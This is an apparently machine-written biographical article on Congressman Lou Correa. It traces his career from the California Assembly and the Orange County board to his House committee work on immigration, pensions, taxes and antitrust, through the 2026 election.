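# Lou Correa: from Orange County politics to Congress

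## Who is Lou Correa, and how did he enter politics?

Jose Luis "Lou" Correa (born January 24, 1958) is a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives from Orange County, California, a large suburban county south-east of Los Angeles. Since January 2017 he has represented the state's 46th District, which includes most of Anaheim and Santa Ana. On November 3, 2026, voters re-elected him to a sixth two-year term, beginning in January 2027. Three days later, with counting unfinished, the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 46* (2026) showed Correa with 96,702 votes (69.2%) and his Republican opponent, David Pan, with 42,956 (30.8%).

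Correa sits on the House Judiciary and Homeland Security committees. His office's biography also lists him as ranking member of the subcommittee on border security. A ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee and leads that party's side in hearings, but the chair, who comes from the majority, decides what the panel takes up. Correa will lose the title in January 2027, whatever post he gets next, because Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats in November and will chair the committees and subcommittees.

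A week after the election, Correa had emergency open-heart surgery. He said it "went well" and that he would return to Washington once doctors cleared him, according to MyNewsLA's *Rep. Lou Correa Recovering After Emergency Heart Surgery* (2026). On the day of the operation, the House voted 211 to 204 for a Republican motion to send a resolution impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to committee, which in practice killed it. Correa had said he supported impeachment. Eleven Democrats missed the vote, enough to have changed the result. Only Correa had announced his absence beforehand, according to ABC News' *Several Democrats missed the crucial Hegseth impeachment vote. Many blamed traffic* (2026).

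He came to Congress after nearly two decades in state and county politics.

| Office | Dates | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| California State Assembly, 69th District | December 1998 – December 2004 | The lower house of the California Legislature, which meets in Sacramento. Its 80 members write state laws and the state budget together with the State Senate. |
| Orange County Board of Supervisors, 1st District | January 2005 – December 2006 | Five elected officials, each chosen by one district, who govern the county and set its budget. |
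| California State Senate, 34th District | December 2006 – December 2014 | The upper house of the Legislature, with 40 members. A bill needs the approval of both houses. |
| US House of Representatives, 46th District | January 2017 – present | The lower house of Congress, which writes federal law together with the US Senate. |

Correa held no elected office between 2014 and 2017. He lost a January 2015 special election to return to the Board of Supervisors by 43 votes. He then served on the California High-Speed Rail Authority, according to the official congressional biography reproduced in Voteview's *CORREA, Jose Luis (1958-)*.

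Term limits account for much of this movement, since they both forced Correa out of office and opened a seat for him. Legislators could then serve three two-year terms in the State Assembly and two four-year terms in the State Senate. Correa won Assembly elections in 1998, 2000 and 2002, the maximum, so in 2004 he ran for the county board instead. Two years later, term limits forced out Joe Dunn, the Democrat who held the 34th Senate District, and Correa left the board to take the open seat. He reached the Senate limit in 2014.

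### Anaheim, university and business

The fullest account of Correa's early life is the Los Angeles Times profile *Orange County's new 'homegrown' congressman plans to bring an immigrant's perspective* (2016), published the month before he entered Congress. He was born in East Los Angeles but spent about five years of his early childhood in Zacatecas, in north-central Mexico. The family then settled in Anaheim, where his father worked in a cardboard factory. Correa started second grade there in the mid-1960s speaking only Spanish. The schools had few bilingual resources, and he struggled with English for years. The family lived in tiny apartments and one-bedroom houses, and moved when the rent got too high.

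Correa ties this history to his politics. "We were a typical immigrant family," he told the newspaper, describing overcrowded homes and the effort to get by. Donald Trump had just won the presidency on a promise of mass deportations, and two-thirds of the residents of Correa's new district were Latino. Correa said his role was to educate, and that new immigrants had come to work hard, not to cheat or steal.

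Official biographies differ from the profile on small points. *Lou Correa*, a page by the Blue Dog Democrats, a group of moderate and fiscally conservative Democrats, says he was born in Orange County and that his father worked at a paper mill. The profile's birthplace, Los Angeles, is more likely to be correct because the congressional biography also gives it.

Correa attended public schools in Anaheim, which the *Meet Lou* page on his campaign website lists as Benjamin Franklin Elementary, Fremont Junior High and Anaheim High School. In 1980 he earned a bachelor's degree in economics from California State University, Fullerton, in northern Orange County. In 1985 he earned degrees in law and business administration from the University of California, Los Angeles. He then worked as an attorney, an investment banker and a real estate broker. Explaining those years, he told the Los Angeles Times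 that someone who grows up poor wants first of all to stop being poor.

### Proposition 187

By his own account, Correa left business for politics because of Proposition 187, a California ballot measure to bar immigrants who were in the United States illegally from public education and health care. Voters, who can make law in California without the Legislature, approved it in November 1994. Courts later struck down the education and health care provisions.

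Correa called the result "a personal insult, a personal hurt". The measure would not have applied to him, since he was a citizen by birth, but it would have kept out of school some children who, like him, had arrived from Mexico without English and with parents in low-paid work. He said he was hurt because Californians had voted for it. Since it was a proposition, he could not blame it on a few politicians in Sacramento.

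He gave this explanation 22 years after the event, in an interview largely about immigration, and people can simplify their motives in hindsight. But it fits his record in state office, where, according to the profile, immigration was the one issue on which he rarely wavered, while he often broke with his party on others. Correa's campaign website adds that he was "recruited" to run for the State Assembly in 1996. The two accounts are compatible, since Proposition 187 may have given him the reason to run and whoever recruited him the opportunity.

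### The 93-vote defeat

Orange County was then a Republican stronghold. At the time of the 1996 election, the Republican leaders of both houses of the Legislature, Curt Pringle in the Assembly and Rob Hurtt in the State Senate, held seats there, as did Bob Dornan, a conservative and longtime congressman. The county took decades to change as much as it has. After the November 2026 election, Biesiada, Elattar and Hicks (2026) reported in *Democrats Dominate Orange County in Midterm Elections* that many "once solidly Republican seats" had gone to Democrats that year.

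The 69th Assembly District, in the Santa Ana and Anaheim area, was one of the better places in Orange County for a Democrat to start. It had more registered Democrats than Republicans, and Democrat Tom Umberg had held the seat for four years before leaving to run for state attorney general in 1994. Jim Morrissey, a Republican who had worked his way up to majority owner of a tool-and-die firm, won it that November, when Proposition 187 was also on the ballot. Local Democrats saw his win as an aberration. "By rights it's ours," the county party's secretary said of the seat in the Los Angeles Times' *Next on Democrats' Wish List*.

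Correa, aged 38 and new to politics, challenged Morrissey in 1996 while Loretta Sanchez, another unknown, challenged Dornan for Congress. Few people expected much of Correa. He said that some polls had put him 20 points behind a month before the election and 12 points behind in the last week. In the event the result hung on the late ballots. Before officials counted the absentee votes he trailed by more than 1,400. The absentee count cut the gap to 308, after which it widened a little to 340, with several thousand ballots still to come. Those broke his way too, by 613 votes to 366, but there were not enough of them. The final totals, which appear in JoinCalifornia's *Lou Correa* and JoinCalifornia's *Jim Morrissey*, two pages of an archive of state elections, were 24,545 for Morrissey and 24,452 for Correa. (The congressional biography describes Correa as an unsuccessful candidate for the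 *nomination* that year. In fact he was the Democratic nominee, and lost the general election.)

Morrissey thought the result was close because Sanchez's strong campaign had probably brought out Correa's supporters as well, and because Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had kept some Republicans at home by conceding too early on election night.

Ruben Gomez, an officer of a Santa Ana union, requested a recount on Correa's behalf at the start of December, hoping to examine several hundred absentee and other ballots that the registrar had rejected. He withdrew the request three days later. Correa said that a recount would be expensive and probably would not change the outcome, and that he cared more about newly registered voters who had been unable to cast their ballots.

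Two Republican strategists gave a different reason in the Los Angeles Times' *Vote Recount Called Off by Assembly Candidate*. They said the parties' leaders in the Assembly had agreed that Democrats would not contest Morrissey's seat and Republicans would not contest the seat of Dennis Cardoza, a Democrat who had won in central California by 84 votes. Democrats held the chamber 43 to 37, so neither seat could change control of it. A spokesman for Pringle objected to the word "deal" but said that such talks would have been appropriate. Correa doubted that anyone would cut such a deal, adding, "but I'm not a Sacramento guy."

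Some of the evidence for a bargain comes from anonymous sources, but the order of events supports it. Morrissey filed a request in Cardoza's district immediately after Gomez filed his, and when Gomez gave up, the spokesman announced that Morrissey would too. None of this shows that Correa knew of an arrangement. He said that the state party had neither encouraged nor discouraged the recount.

### The 1998 rematch

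Sanchez had beaten Dornan by fewer than 1,000 votes. Some local Democrats held Correa's defeat against him because they thought his campaign should have been able to follow Sanchez and President Bill Clinton to victory, the Los Angeles Times' *Winning Morrissey's Assembly Seat Is a 'Top Priority,' Democrats Say* (1998) reported. Two possible rivals for the Democratic nomination surfaced that winter, but state party leaders, for whom the seat was a priority, helped clear the field for Correa. He blamed his earlier loss on inexperience and said he now had a feel for how to run a campaign.

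Both men had reason to appeal to centrist voters. According to *69TH ASSEMBLY DISTRICT*, a short Los Angeles Times guide to the race, Morrissey had softened his conservative voting record after his near defeat but still wanted tax cuts, private school vouchers, less regulation of business and tougher criminal sentences. The guide described Correa as a moderate who was relying on the name recognition he had gained in 1996 and a large Democratic effort to turn out voters.

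Correa won easily. The usual figure is 54% to 43%, which seems to come from the count published two days after the election. The later totals in JoinCalifornia's archive, 23,664 votes to 18,323, imply a slightly wider margin.

Correa won with 788 fewer votes than he had received when he lost two years before, while Morrissey's vote fell by 6,222. Turnout usually drops when there is no presidential contest, and in the 69th District nearly all of the drop was on the Republican side. The Democratic turnout effort may have worked, Republicans may have lost interest in Morrissey, or some Republicans may have switched to Correa while some of his earlier supporters stayed home. The totals alone are not enough to tell which of these happened. But they suggest that Correa owed his first victory less to new support than to getting about as many votes in a lower-turnout year as he had in 1996.

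Democrats went from 43 Assembly seats to 48 statewide that November. In central Orange County they also took the 34th Senate District, where Joe Dunn unseated Hurtt, who had led the Senate's Republicans until that spring. Wylie Aitken, who had run Sanchez's first campaign, later called the wins by Sanchez, Correa and Dunn "the beginning of significant new leadership coming to Orange County". The three seats did not make the county Democratic, but the gains lasted. Correa later succeeded both of the others, Dunn in the State Senate in 2006 and Sanchez in Congress in 2017.

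## What did he do in the Legislature and on the county board?

In his six years in the State Assembly, Correa chaired two standing committees: Business and Professions, and Public Employees, Retirement and Social Security. He also chaired select committees, which study a single subject, on mobile homes and on the reuse of El Toro, a Marine Corps air station in Orange County.

He seems to have led the retirement committee within months of arriving. A May 1999 roll call in the California Legislature's *Votes* (1999) lists his name first and out of alphabetical order, where a chair's name usually goes. The committee voted 7 to 0 that day for his bill on the state teachers' pension system, AB 429, and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills considered uncontroversial.

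### SB 400 and public pensions

Four months later the Legislature passed SB 400, a much larger pension bill. Steven Greenhut, a columnist who likes Correa but has often disagreed with him, calls Correa the bill's "principal co-author" in the R Street Institute's *Lou Correa’s opportunity in Washington*, written after the 2016 election. The California Legislature's *SB 400* (1999) lists both Correa and Senator Burton as principal coauthors, and Senator Ortiz as the author.

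SB 400 raised pensions for most state employees. Under the old formula for the California Highway Patrol, known as "2% at 50", an officer who retired at 50 received 2% of final pay for each year of service. The bill changed the formula to "3% at 50" and raised the cap on an officer's pension from 80% of final pay to 90%. Other state peace officers and firefighters went from 2.5% to 3% at age 55. Most civilian employees could get 2% for each year of service at 55 instead of 60.

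For a patrol officer with 25 years of service and final pay of $60,000, the gain depends on when the officer retires, because the old percentage rose with age, reaching 2.7% at 55.

| Age at retirement | Yearly pension, old formula | Yearly pension, SB 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% × 25 × $60,000 = $30,000 | 3% × 25 × $60,000 = $45,000 |
| 55 | 2.7% × 25 × $60,000 = $40,500 | 3% × 25 × $60,000 = $45,000 |

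An officer who leaves at 50 gets half as much again, every year for life.

The new percentage also applied to years that officers had already worked. Suppose the officer retiring at 50 had served 20 of the 25 years before the change. Those 20 years account for $12,000 of the extra $15,000 a year. But during that time the state and the officer had paid into the fund on the assumption that each year of service would earn 2%, so nobody had set aside money for the additional 1%. Over a 30-year retirement, the unfunded part comes to $360,000 before any cost-of-living increases. If investment gains don't cover it, employers have to pay more later.

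Local governments could adopt the patrol formula for their own police and firefighters. The City of Santa Ana's *Contract Amendment Cost Analysis* estimated the cost of "3% at 50" for one of the cities Correa represented. In that analysis too, future contributions must cover whatever current assets do not.

In 1999 this looked affordable. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), which manages the pensions and sponsored the bill, had earned an average of 13.5% a year for a decade and had more money than it needed to meet its existing promises. Its president said SB 400 would not cost "a dime of additional taxpayer money", according to the reporter Ed Mendel's *How CalPERS-sponsored bill increased pensions* (Calpensions, 2019). Legislators heard that the state's annual payment would stay below $766 million for at least ten years. They did not see a CalPERS forecast that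 it would reach $3.9 billion if investments returned only 4.4% a year. Returns were even lower, at 3.1%, and the payment in 2009 was $3.9 billion.

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 70 to 7. Even some conservative Republicans, allies of the prison guards' union, were friendly to the public employee unions.

Greenhut says SB 400 has done more damage to California's finances than any other measure he can recall. Tony Oliveira, a county supervisor who sat on the CalPERS board, told Comstock's that it might be "one of the worst public policy decisions" in the state's history. CalPERS disagrees, attributing 18% of the growth in the state's pension payments between 1997 and 2014 to SB 400 and 46% to investment results and changes in assumptions, methods and contributions. The case against the law is stronger for local governments, which those figures leave out. Many of them copied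 the patrol formula and spend a larger share of their budgets on police and firefighters than the state does.

Given those margins, SB 400 would have passed without Correa, but as chair of the Assembly's public pensions committee he was better placed than most members to ask what would happen if the market fell. Correa did not defend the bill when Greenhut raised the matter in 2016. "Looking forward, lesson learned," he said, adding that pension decisions had to allow for falling as well as rising markets.

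### The Board of Supervisors

In November 2004 Correa won the 1st District seat on the Board of Supervisors, which covered Santa Ana, Garden Grove and Westminster. He was the first Democrat on the board since 1987. People often introduced him as the county's new Latino supervisor, Greenhut recalls, and he liked to reply that he was the supervisor for everyone in the district.

In July 2006 Correa and fellow supervisor Chris Norby voted against giving Sheriff Michael Carona nearly $400,000 for a survey of public attitudes to his department. The questions included whether people had a favorable impression of the sheriff, and critics called it a political poll at public expense. The request failed on a 2–2 vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Board Fails to Fund Poll for Sheriff*.

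Carona had more success that October with a plan to have deputies check the immigration status of people booked into the county jail. The board approved it 3 to 1 on October 17, with Correa dissenting and Tom Wilson absent, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported. Under the agreement, deputies would prepare case files on people in the country illegally and tell the federal government whom to detain. By December, 14 deputies had taken four weeks of federal training and started work, according to the Orange County Grand Jury's *ICE in Orange County* (2007).

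The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group, had urged the supervisors to reject the plan. It argued that the work would take deputies away from their regular duties, and that mixing policing with immigration enforcement would make it harder to serve groups such as day laborers and victims of domestic violence. Supporters answered that the checks applied only to people already in custody. A writer for FlashReport, a conservative political site, called the proposal "hardly extreme or controversial" because neighboring counties already did the same. The writer was "extremely surprised" to see Correa move to the left just before an election.

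Correa was then three weeks from the general election for the 34th State Senate district. He had beaten Tom Umberg, his successor in the Assembly, in the June primary and faced Lynn Daucher, a Republican assemblywoman, in November. He trailed on election night but won by 1,392 votes once officials had counted the remaining ballots. The jail vote may have pleased some Latino voters, but it also gave Daucher's supporters an issue in a close race. The agreement was going to pass whatever he did, so it is hard to explain his dissent as caution.

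### The deciding vote on the 2009 budget

That makes his conduct on taxes easier to understand. By early 2009 California faced a budget gap that the California Department of Finance (2009) put at $41.6 billion. Tax increases needed a two-thirds majority in each house of the Legislature, as did the budget at the time, which meant 27 votes in the 40-seat State Senate. Democrats had 24 senators, including Correa, and one seat was vacant, so they needed all of their own members and three Republicans.

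Correa opposed raising taxes, so Democrats could not always count on his vote. On December 18, 2008, he was the only Democrat to vote no on a package of sales, income, fuel and oil taxes, according to the roll call in the California Legislature's *Unofficial Ballot* (2008). The package passed 23 to 15 because Democrats had designed it to need only a simple majority, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, vetoed it.

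The governor and legislative leaders then negotiated a mix of taxes, cuts and borrowing. The California Legislature's *Unofficial Ballot* (2009) records no vote by Correa when the Senate's budget committee took up one of the bills on February 14. That day lawmakers added a provision giving Orange County an extra $35 million in property tax revenue in each of the next two fiscal years, and up to $50 million a year after that. TheLiberalOC's *State Budget Stalls*, a post on a local Democratic blog, credited Correa with securing the money and said he now appeared ready to vote for the plan. IVN's *Lock Them in Until it Passes* called him "a waffling Democrat from Santa Ana elected on a no-tax pledge".

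Early on Wednesday, February 18, the tax bill failed with 23 votes in favor and 12 against. Correa and three Republicans abstained. Darrell Steinberg, the Democratic leader of the Senate, believed Correa would vote yes once one more Republican supported the bill, according to California Healthline's *Vote on Tax Hikes in California Budget Falls Short, Talks Continue*. The bill needed 27 votes in favor under a two-thirds rule, so abstaining did as much to stop it as voting no. But an abstention was easier to reverse, and it spared Correa from going on record for a tax increase that might never pass.

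The missing Republican vote was Abel Maldonado's. In return, he demanded a measure to replace party primaries with what became the top-two primary, the system under which Correa later ran for Congress. Many Democrats hated the idea. Steinberg spent much of Wednesday persuading them, while Schwarzenegger lobbied Maldonado over lunch. Negotiators also dropped a 12-cent-a-gallon gasoline tax increase. The Senate passed the package at about 6 a.m. on February 19, near the end of a 45-hour session that the Los Angeles Times described in *The tense countdown to approval*.

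Vote Smart, which tracks legislative votes, recorded the Senate vote on the tax bill as 27 to 12. The package contained $12.8 billion in tax increases and $15.1 billion in cuts, according to Education Week's *Education News in Brief* (2009). This time Correa voted yes. "That probably saved the state and we didn't have a vote to spare," Steinberg told the Los Angeles Times in 2016.

Steinberg was right about the numbers, but there were exactly 27 votes in favor, so each of the other 26 senators who voted yes was just as decisive. Correa supported taxes he disliked when the state was running short of cash, but he waited until his county had been promised money and the last Republican vote needed had been found. That could have been good bargaining, caution or both. The California Legislature's *Unofficial Ballot* (2009) again shows no vote from him on June 30, when the Senate voted 22 to 15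 for revisions to the same budget, although senators miss votes for many reasons.

### Independence and immigration

Correa won a second Senate term in 2010 against Anaheim city council member Lucille Kring. He broke with his party on issues other than taxes. He voted against an overhaul of the state's health care system, which Schwarzenegger later vetoed. In 2010 he received the lowest score of any Democrat in the Legislature from Equality California, an LGBT rights group. Six years later he said he had "evolved" on LGBT issues. As a congressman-elect he promised a bill to reverse dishonorable discharges under "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the policy that had barred openly gay people from the military.

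On immigration he was much closer to other Democrats. He voted repeatedly for bills to give driver's licenses to immigrants who were in the country illegally. He also wrote SB 141, a 2013 law on college tuition for the children of deported parents.

SB 141 covered U.S. citizens who had left California because a parent was deported or departed voluntarily. They lost their state residency by living abroad, so if they came back for college they faced the higher nonresident tuition at public universities. According to a May analysis (California Legislature, 2013), the bill required community colleges and the California State University to charge these students the resident rate and asked the University of California to do the same. Students qualified if they were in their first year, could show financial need, had lived in California immediately before moving abroad and had attended secondary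 school there for at least three years.

Correa presented the bill as a matter of fairness to citizens. His office said in an August 2013 press release that it would "restore access" for young Americans who were "forced to live abroad"; the release appears in New Santa Ana's *Assembly Committee Approves Legislation to Increase College Access for Deported U.S. Citizens* (2013). This case was easier to make to Republicans than one for immigrants without legal status. The Senate first passed the bill 35 to 1, and the roll call in a later California Legislature (2013) analysis shows nine Republicans in favor. It approved the final version 35 to 4 on September 11, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on October 5, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2013).

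Colleagues called him "Sweet Lou" for his manner, even though he voted against many of their bills. Don Perata, who led the Senate before Steinberg, once locked Correa out of his office for associating with moderate Democrats. Yet in 2016 Perata praised his judgement, saying that many politicians "put a wet finger in the air" to find out what to do, whereas "Lou just intuitively knew" what his district wanted.

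Perata's praise and IVN's complaint about waffling can describe the same behavior, because a senator who understands his district well will often vote as a cautious one would, especially if he won his seat by 1,392 votes. The jail vote is better evidence of conviction, because Correa stood alone on it and had little to gain from doing so. On taxes, he kept his options open until late.

### The 43-vote defeat

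When Correa reached the Senate's term limit in 2014, Janet Nguyen, a Republican who had earlier succeeded him on the Board of Supervisors, won his seat. Her move left his old county seat vacant, and he ran for it in a special election on January 27, 2015.

His main opponent was Andrew Do, a Republican and former Garden Grove councilman. At one point in the count, Correa trailed by two votes out of more than 42,000. He lost by 43 votes, about a tenth of a percentage point.

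## How did he reach Congress, and what has he done there?

Correa's next opportunity came when Loretta Sanchez, a fellow newcomer in 1996, gave up her House seat to run for the US Senate in 2016. She lost that race to Kamala Harris. Her seat, the 46th District, covered the part of Orange County where Correa had been winning and losing elections for 20 years.

### The 2016 race

Three Democrats, four Republicans and an independent ran in the June 2016 primary, according to Ballotpedia's *California's 46th Congressional District election, 2016*. In a top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot, any voter can choose any of them, and the two with the most votes advance to the November election. Correa came first with 40,880 votes, or 43.7%.

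The contest for second place was much closer. Bob Peterson, a Republican who had raised only $26,000, led Garden Grove mayor Bao Nguyen, a Democrat, by 492 votes in the ballots counted on Election Day. Later ballots favored Nguyen, who led by 1,650 votes with a few hundred left to count. Martin Wisckol reported in *Bao Nguyen up against Lou Correa* that Nguyen had 14.6% and Peterson 12.8%. Joe Dunn, the Democrat whom Correa had succeeded in the State Senate, came fourth with 12.4%, although he had more campaign money than Nguyen and Peterson combined.

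Republicans missed the November ballot because they had too many candidates. The three Democrats took about 71% of the vote, which left about 29% for the other five candidates. A single Republican with most of that 29% would have finished well ahead of Nguyen.

Nguyen, then 36, had come to the United States at three months old from a refugee camp in Thailand, after his parents fled Vietnam. He was openly gay and the first Vietnamese American mayor of Garden Grove. He called himself a liberal and supported Bernie Sanders for president, while Correa supported Hillary Clinton. Nguyen's background did not guarantee him the votes of Little Saigon, the center of Orange County's Vietnamese community. When he was a student, much of the community turned out to welcome John McCain at a rally there, and Nguyen went in a T-shirt protesting a slur McCain had used. The story comes from a Los Angeles Times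 article excerpted in UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *In this Orange County congressional race, an unusually difficult choice* (2016).

The state Democratic Party and Sanchez endorsed Correa. He also had more than three times as much money as Nguyen by the end of the year, $951,733 to $281,524, according to ProPublica's *California's 46th District House Race*. He won with 70% of the vote.

Correa's 70% in November does not prove that Democrats preferred him. Tracy Wood, a reporter for the local news site Voice of OC, reported that roughly 49% of the district's registered voters were Democrats, 24% were Republicans and 23% had no party. If turnout had matched registration and everyone outside the Democratic Party had voted for Correa, he would have needed only about two in five Democrats to reach 70%. The primary is better evidence, because Republicans had their own candidates then and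 Correa still won 62% of the votes cast for the three Democrats. He would probably have beaten Nguyen in an ordinary party primary too, but by a smaller margin than in November.

### The 46th District and later elections

About 748,000 people live in the 46th District. About 65% are Hispanic, 15% Asian and 15% white, and the median household income is just under $98,000. The district includes Disneyland and is the most Latino and most Democratic of Orange County's congressional districts.

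Sanchez's seat was the 46th District until 2003, when mapmakers renumbered it the 47th and made the 46th a largely coastal district, which elected a Republican, Dana Rohrabacher. In 2013, the 46th again became the district for Anaheim and Santa Ana. Since the lines changed again in 2023, it has consisted of Santa Ana, Stanton, most of Anaheim and parts of Orange and Fullerton.

In November 2025 California voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the state's congressional map mid-decade to win Democrats about five more seats, in response to Republican redistricting in Texas. The 46th was already safe for Democrats, and its partisan balance hardly changed. Cook Political Report's *California CA-46 House 2026* scores it D+10, down from D+11, meaning the Democratic share of its presidential vote runs about ten points above the national share.

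| Year | Correa | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 115,248 (70.0%) | Bao Nguyen, Democrat: 49,345 (30.0%) |
| 2018 | 102,278 (69.1%) | Russell Lambert, Republican: 45,638 (30.9%) |
| 2020 | 157,803 (68.8%) | James Waters, Republican: 71,716 (31.2%) |
| 2022 | 78,041 (61.8%) | Christopher Gonzales, Republican: 48,257 (38.2%) |
| 2024 | 134,013 (63.4%) | David Pan, Republican: 77,279 (36.6%) |
| 2026 (incomplete count, November 6) | 96,702 (69.2%) | David Pan, Republican: 42,956 (30.8%) |

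Correa has never come close to losing, but the district became less Democratic for a time. Within its recent boundaries, Clinton beat Donald Trump by 40 points in 2016, Joe Biden beat him by 30 in 2020, and Harris beat him by 17 in 2024. Correa won his own race by 27 that year. He may have kept some voters who had stopped supporting the Democratic presidential candidate, although the two margins are not strictly comparable because minor candidates took a few percent of the presidential vote.

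The 2026 primary shows how much the results of the top-two system depend on who enters. Correa again faced Democratic challengers, and the three together had 15% in an early count by the California Secretary of State. Pan, the only Republican, took second place with 33%, so Correa had a conventional November race against a Republican.

### Committees

In 2016 Correa hoped for seats on the committees that handle transportation and financial services, but he has served mainly on Homeland Security and Judiciary. He was assigned to those two in January 2023 for the 118th Congress (2023–2024). He already knew Homeland Security well, and Bennie Thompson, its senior Democrat, spoke of his "many years of experience and leadership" there. He kept both assignments in the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027.

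The Judiciary Committee handles federal courts, law enforcement agencies, immigration law, antitrust, patents and civil liberties. The Homeland Security Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and covers subjects including border security, cybersecurity, counterterrorism, election security and the Secret Service, according to *Rep. Correa Named to House Homeland Security and Judiciary Committees* (Office of Rep. Lou Correa, 2023). Because immigration falls partly under each committee, Correa can work on immigration law in Judiciary and question the agencies that enforce it in Homeland Security.

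Legisletter's *J. Luis Correa*, a listing of his posts in the 119th Congress, shows him on four subcommittees:

- Border Security and Enforcement (Homeland Security), as ranking member
- Counterterrorism and Intelligence (Homeland Security)
- The Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust (Judiciary)
- Immigration Integrity, Security, and Enforcement (Judiciary)

He has been ranking member on border security since February 2023. The post lets him help choose the minority's witnesses and direct its staff, but he cannot put a bill to a vote or issue a subpoena on his own. So he has been able to criticize immigration enforcement but not to force changes to it.

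Democrats take control in January 2027, which makes Correa an obvious candidate to chair the border panel, but the party assigns posts again in each new Congress. In 2023, his committees and his border post did not become public until several weeks after the new Congress met.

In July 2024 House leaders also made Correa one of six Democrats on a temporary bipartisan task force investigating that month's attempted assassination of Trump in Pennsylvania. The work was close to that of Homeland Security, since the Secret Service was responsible for protecting Trump. Correa had been in the House chamber when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and had afterwards backed Trump's impeachment.

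### Border security and immigration raids

The border subcommittee oversees three agencies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the border and its official crossings. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country. US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides immigration applications, including many for asylum.

When Correa took the post, Republicans were attacking President Biden's handling of the border. In the Office of Rep. Lou Correa's *Rep. Correa Named Ranking Member of Border Security and Enforcement Subcommittee* (2023), Correa promised "justice for asylum seekers", a secure border and less fentanyl on the streets, and offered to work with Republicans on all three. Two weeks earlier he had blamed "35 years of inaction on immigration reform", which put the fault on Congress under both parties.

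By June 2026 Trump was back in office, and little of the bipartisan tone remained. Correa's *Joint Hearing Statement* (2026), delivered at a hearing on the Canadian border, began by praising Canada as an ally and trading partner and committing Democrats to "a lawful, secure northern border". The rest mostly attacked ICE and CBP. He said that masked agents were harassing citizens and that officers were stopping people because of their skin color, accent or job. "Back home people ask me if they need to carry their passports," he said, adding that they now asked whether even a passport would be enough.

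One of his complaints was that the department's leaders had told agents they could enter homes with administrative warrants, which a supervisor inside the immigration agencies can sign without independent review. A judicial warrant, by contrast, requires a judge to decide that the government has good enough grounds. Correa called the instruction a clear violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. He also cited the deaths of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, two US citizens shot in Minneapolis, and the wounding of Marimar Martinez, whom a Border Patrol agent shot five times in Chicago.

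His other argument, which should matter even to people untroubled by the raids, was that the administration had diverted agents from other work to reach a target of a million deportations a year. He said it had taken thousands of agents off investigations of child sex trafficking, money laundering and fentanyl, and had moved officers from the understaffed northern border to sweeps in American cities without training them for that work. Opponents of the Orange County jail plan, which Correa voted against in 2006, had made a similar point about sheriff's deputies.

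Correa's argument about staffing is strong if the numbers are right, because agents can't work in two places at once. But he gave no figures for how many officers had left the northern border or what had got past those who remained. He showed that the policy did some harm, but not how much. His complaint about warrants doesn't depend on such figures, because if the Constitution requires a judge's approval, it does so however many people the raids catch.

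Correa said in both 2023 and 2026 that the government should secure the border, and he has sponsored a bill on border technology. He has not argued against enforcement itself, but the policy he was responding to changed. Under Biden he could present security and fair treatment as parts of one bipartisan reform, while under Trump he argued that the raids were damaging both.

### Antitrust and business

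Correa is further from most of his party on the regulation of business. In 2022 he was one of 16 House Democrats to vote against the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and pay a fee toward its review. The bill raised the fee for the biggest deals and cut it for the smallest. It also helped state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the courts they chose, and required merging companies to disclose subsidies from hostile foreign governments. Congress enacted these measures that December.

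Supporters of the bill argued that regulators needed more money to take on very large companies, and that defendants could slow a state's lawsuit by getting it moved to another court. Opponents objected to giving more money and power to regulators they considered too hostile to business. Correa voted against the bill, but the House voted on the package as a whole, so it is unclear from his vote which part he disliked.

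The following June, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2023) wrote to Democratic leaders recommending Correa to replace David Cicilline, who had resigned from Congress, as the top Democrat on the antitrust subcommittee. The caucus cited Correa's earlier careers, the committees he had chaired in Sacramento, and his position as the highest-ranking Latino on the Judiciary Committee. It did not mention the 2022 vote or describe his views on antitrust law. Those were sound reasons to think him qualified, but a Democrat who wanted tougher enforcement would also have wanted to know how he meant to use the post.

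The U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorsed Correa in October 2026, praising his work to curb retail theft and "frivolous lawsuits" and to speed up permits. It also thanked him for his leadership in a new Free Enterprise Caucus (*U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. Lou Correa for California's Forty-Sixth Congressional District*, 2026).

### Leaving and rejoining the Blue Dogs

In January 2019, Correa became co-chair for communications of the Blue Dog Coalition. The group formed after the 1994 election, when Democrats lost the House for the first time in four decades. Its founders thought the party had moved too far left, and they focused the group on sound public finances and national security. It had 54 members in 2009 and 2010 but was much smaller by the time he took the role.

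Correa left the Blue Dogs four years later. Some members wanted to rename the group the Common Sense Caucus because they thought the old name suggested social conservatism and an "old boys' club". They lost the argument and left together, leaving seven members and no women, according to Roll Call's *Waning Blue Dogs eschew branding in favor of taking down 'weirdos'* (2023). Jared Golden of Maine, who became a co-chair that spring, called the dispute "a sideshow" and said that some of those who left had perhaps joined for the wrong reason. Correa, by then a reliable supporter of abortion rights, had some reason to dislike a name that suggested social conservatism.

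Correa rejoined the Blue Dog Coalition even though its name had not changed. On February 10, 2025, the coalition announced that he would be co-chair for policy and legislative strategy. PNW Ag Network's *Gluesenkamp Perez Named To Leadership Of Blue Dog Coalition* identifies Adam Gray, a new congressman from California, as the new member who brought the group to ten, so Correa had probably rejoined before then. The coalition still listed him as a co-chair in November 2026.

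The day after the announcement, Correa led most of the Blue Dog Coalition in writing to Republican leaders about the 2017 tax cuts, many of which were due to expire. His office's *Correa Leads Blue Dog Coalition Push for Bipartisan, Fiscally Responsible Talks* (2025) says the letter opposed extending them all and asked for a "bipartisan, budget-neutral solution", meaning one that would not add to the deficit. Republicans extended most of the cuts that July without any Democratic votes.

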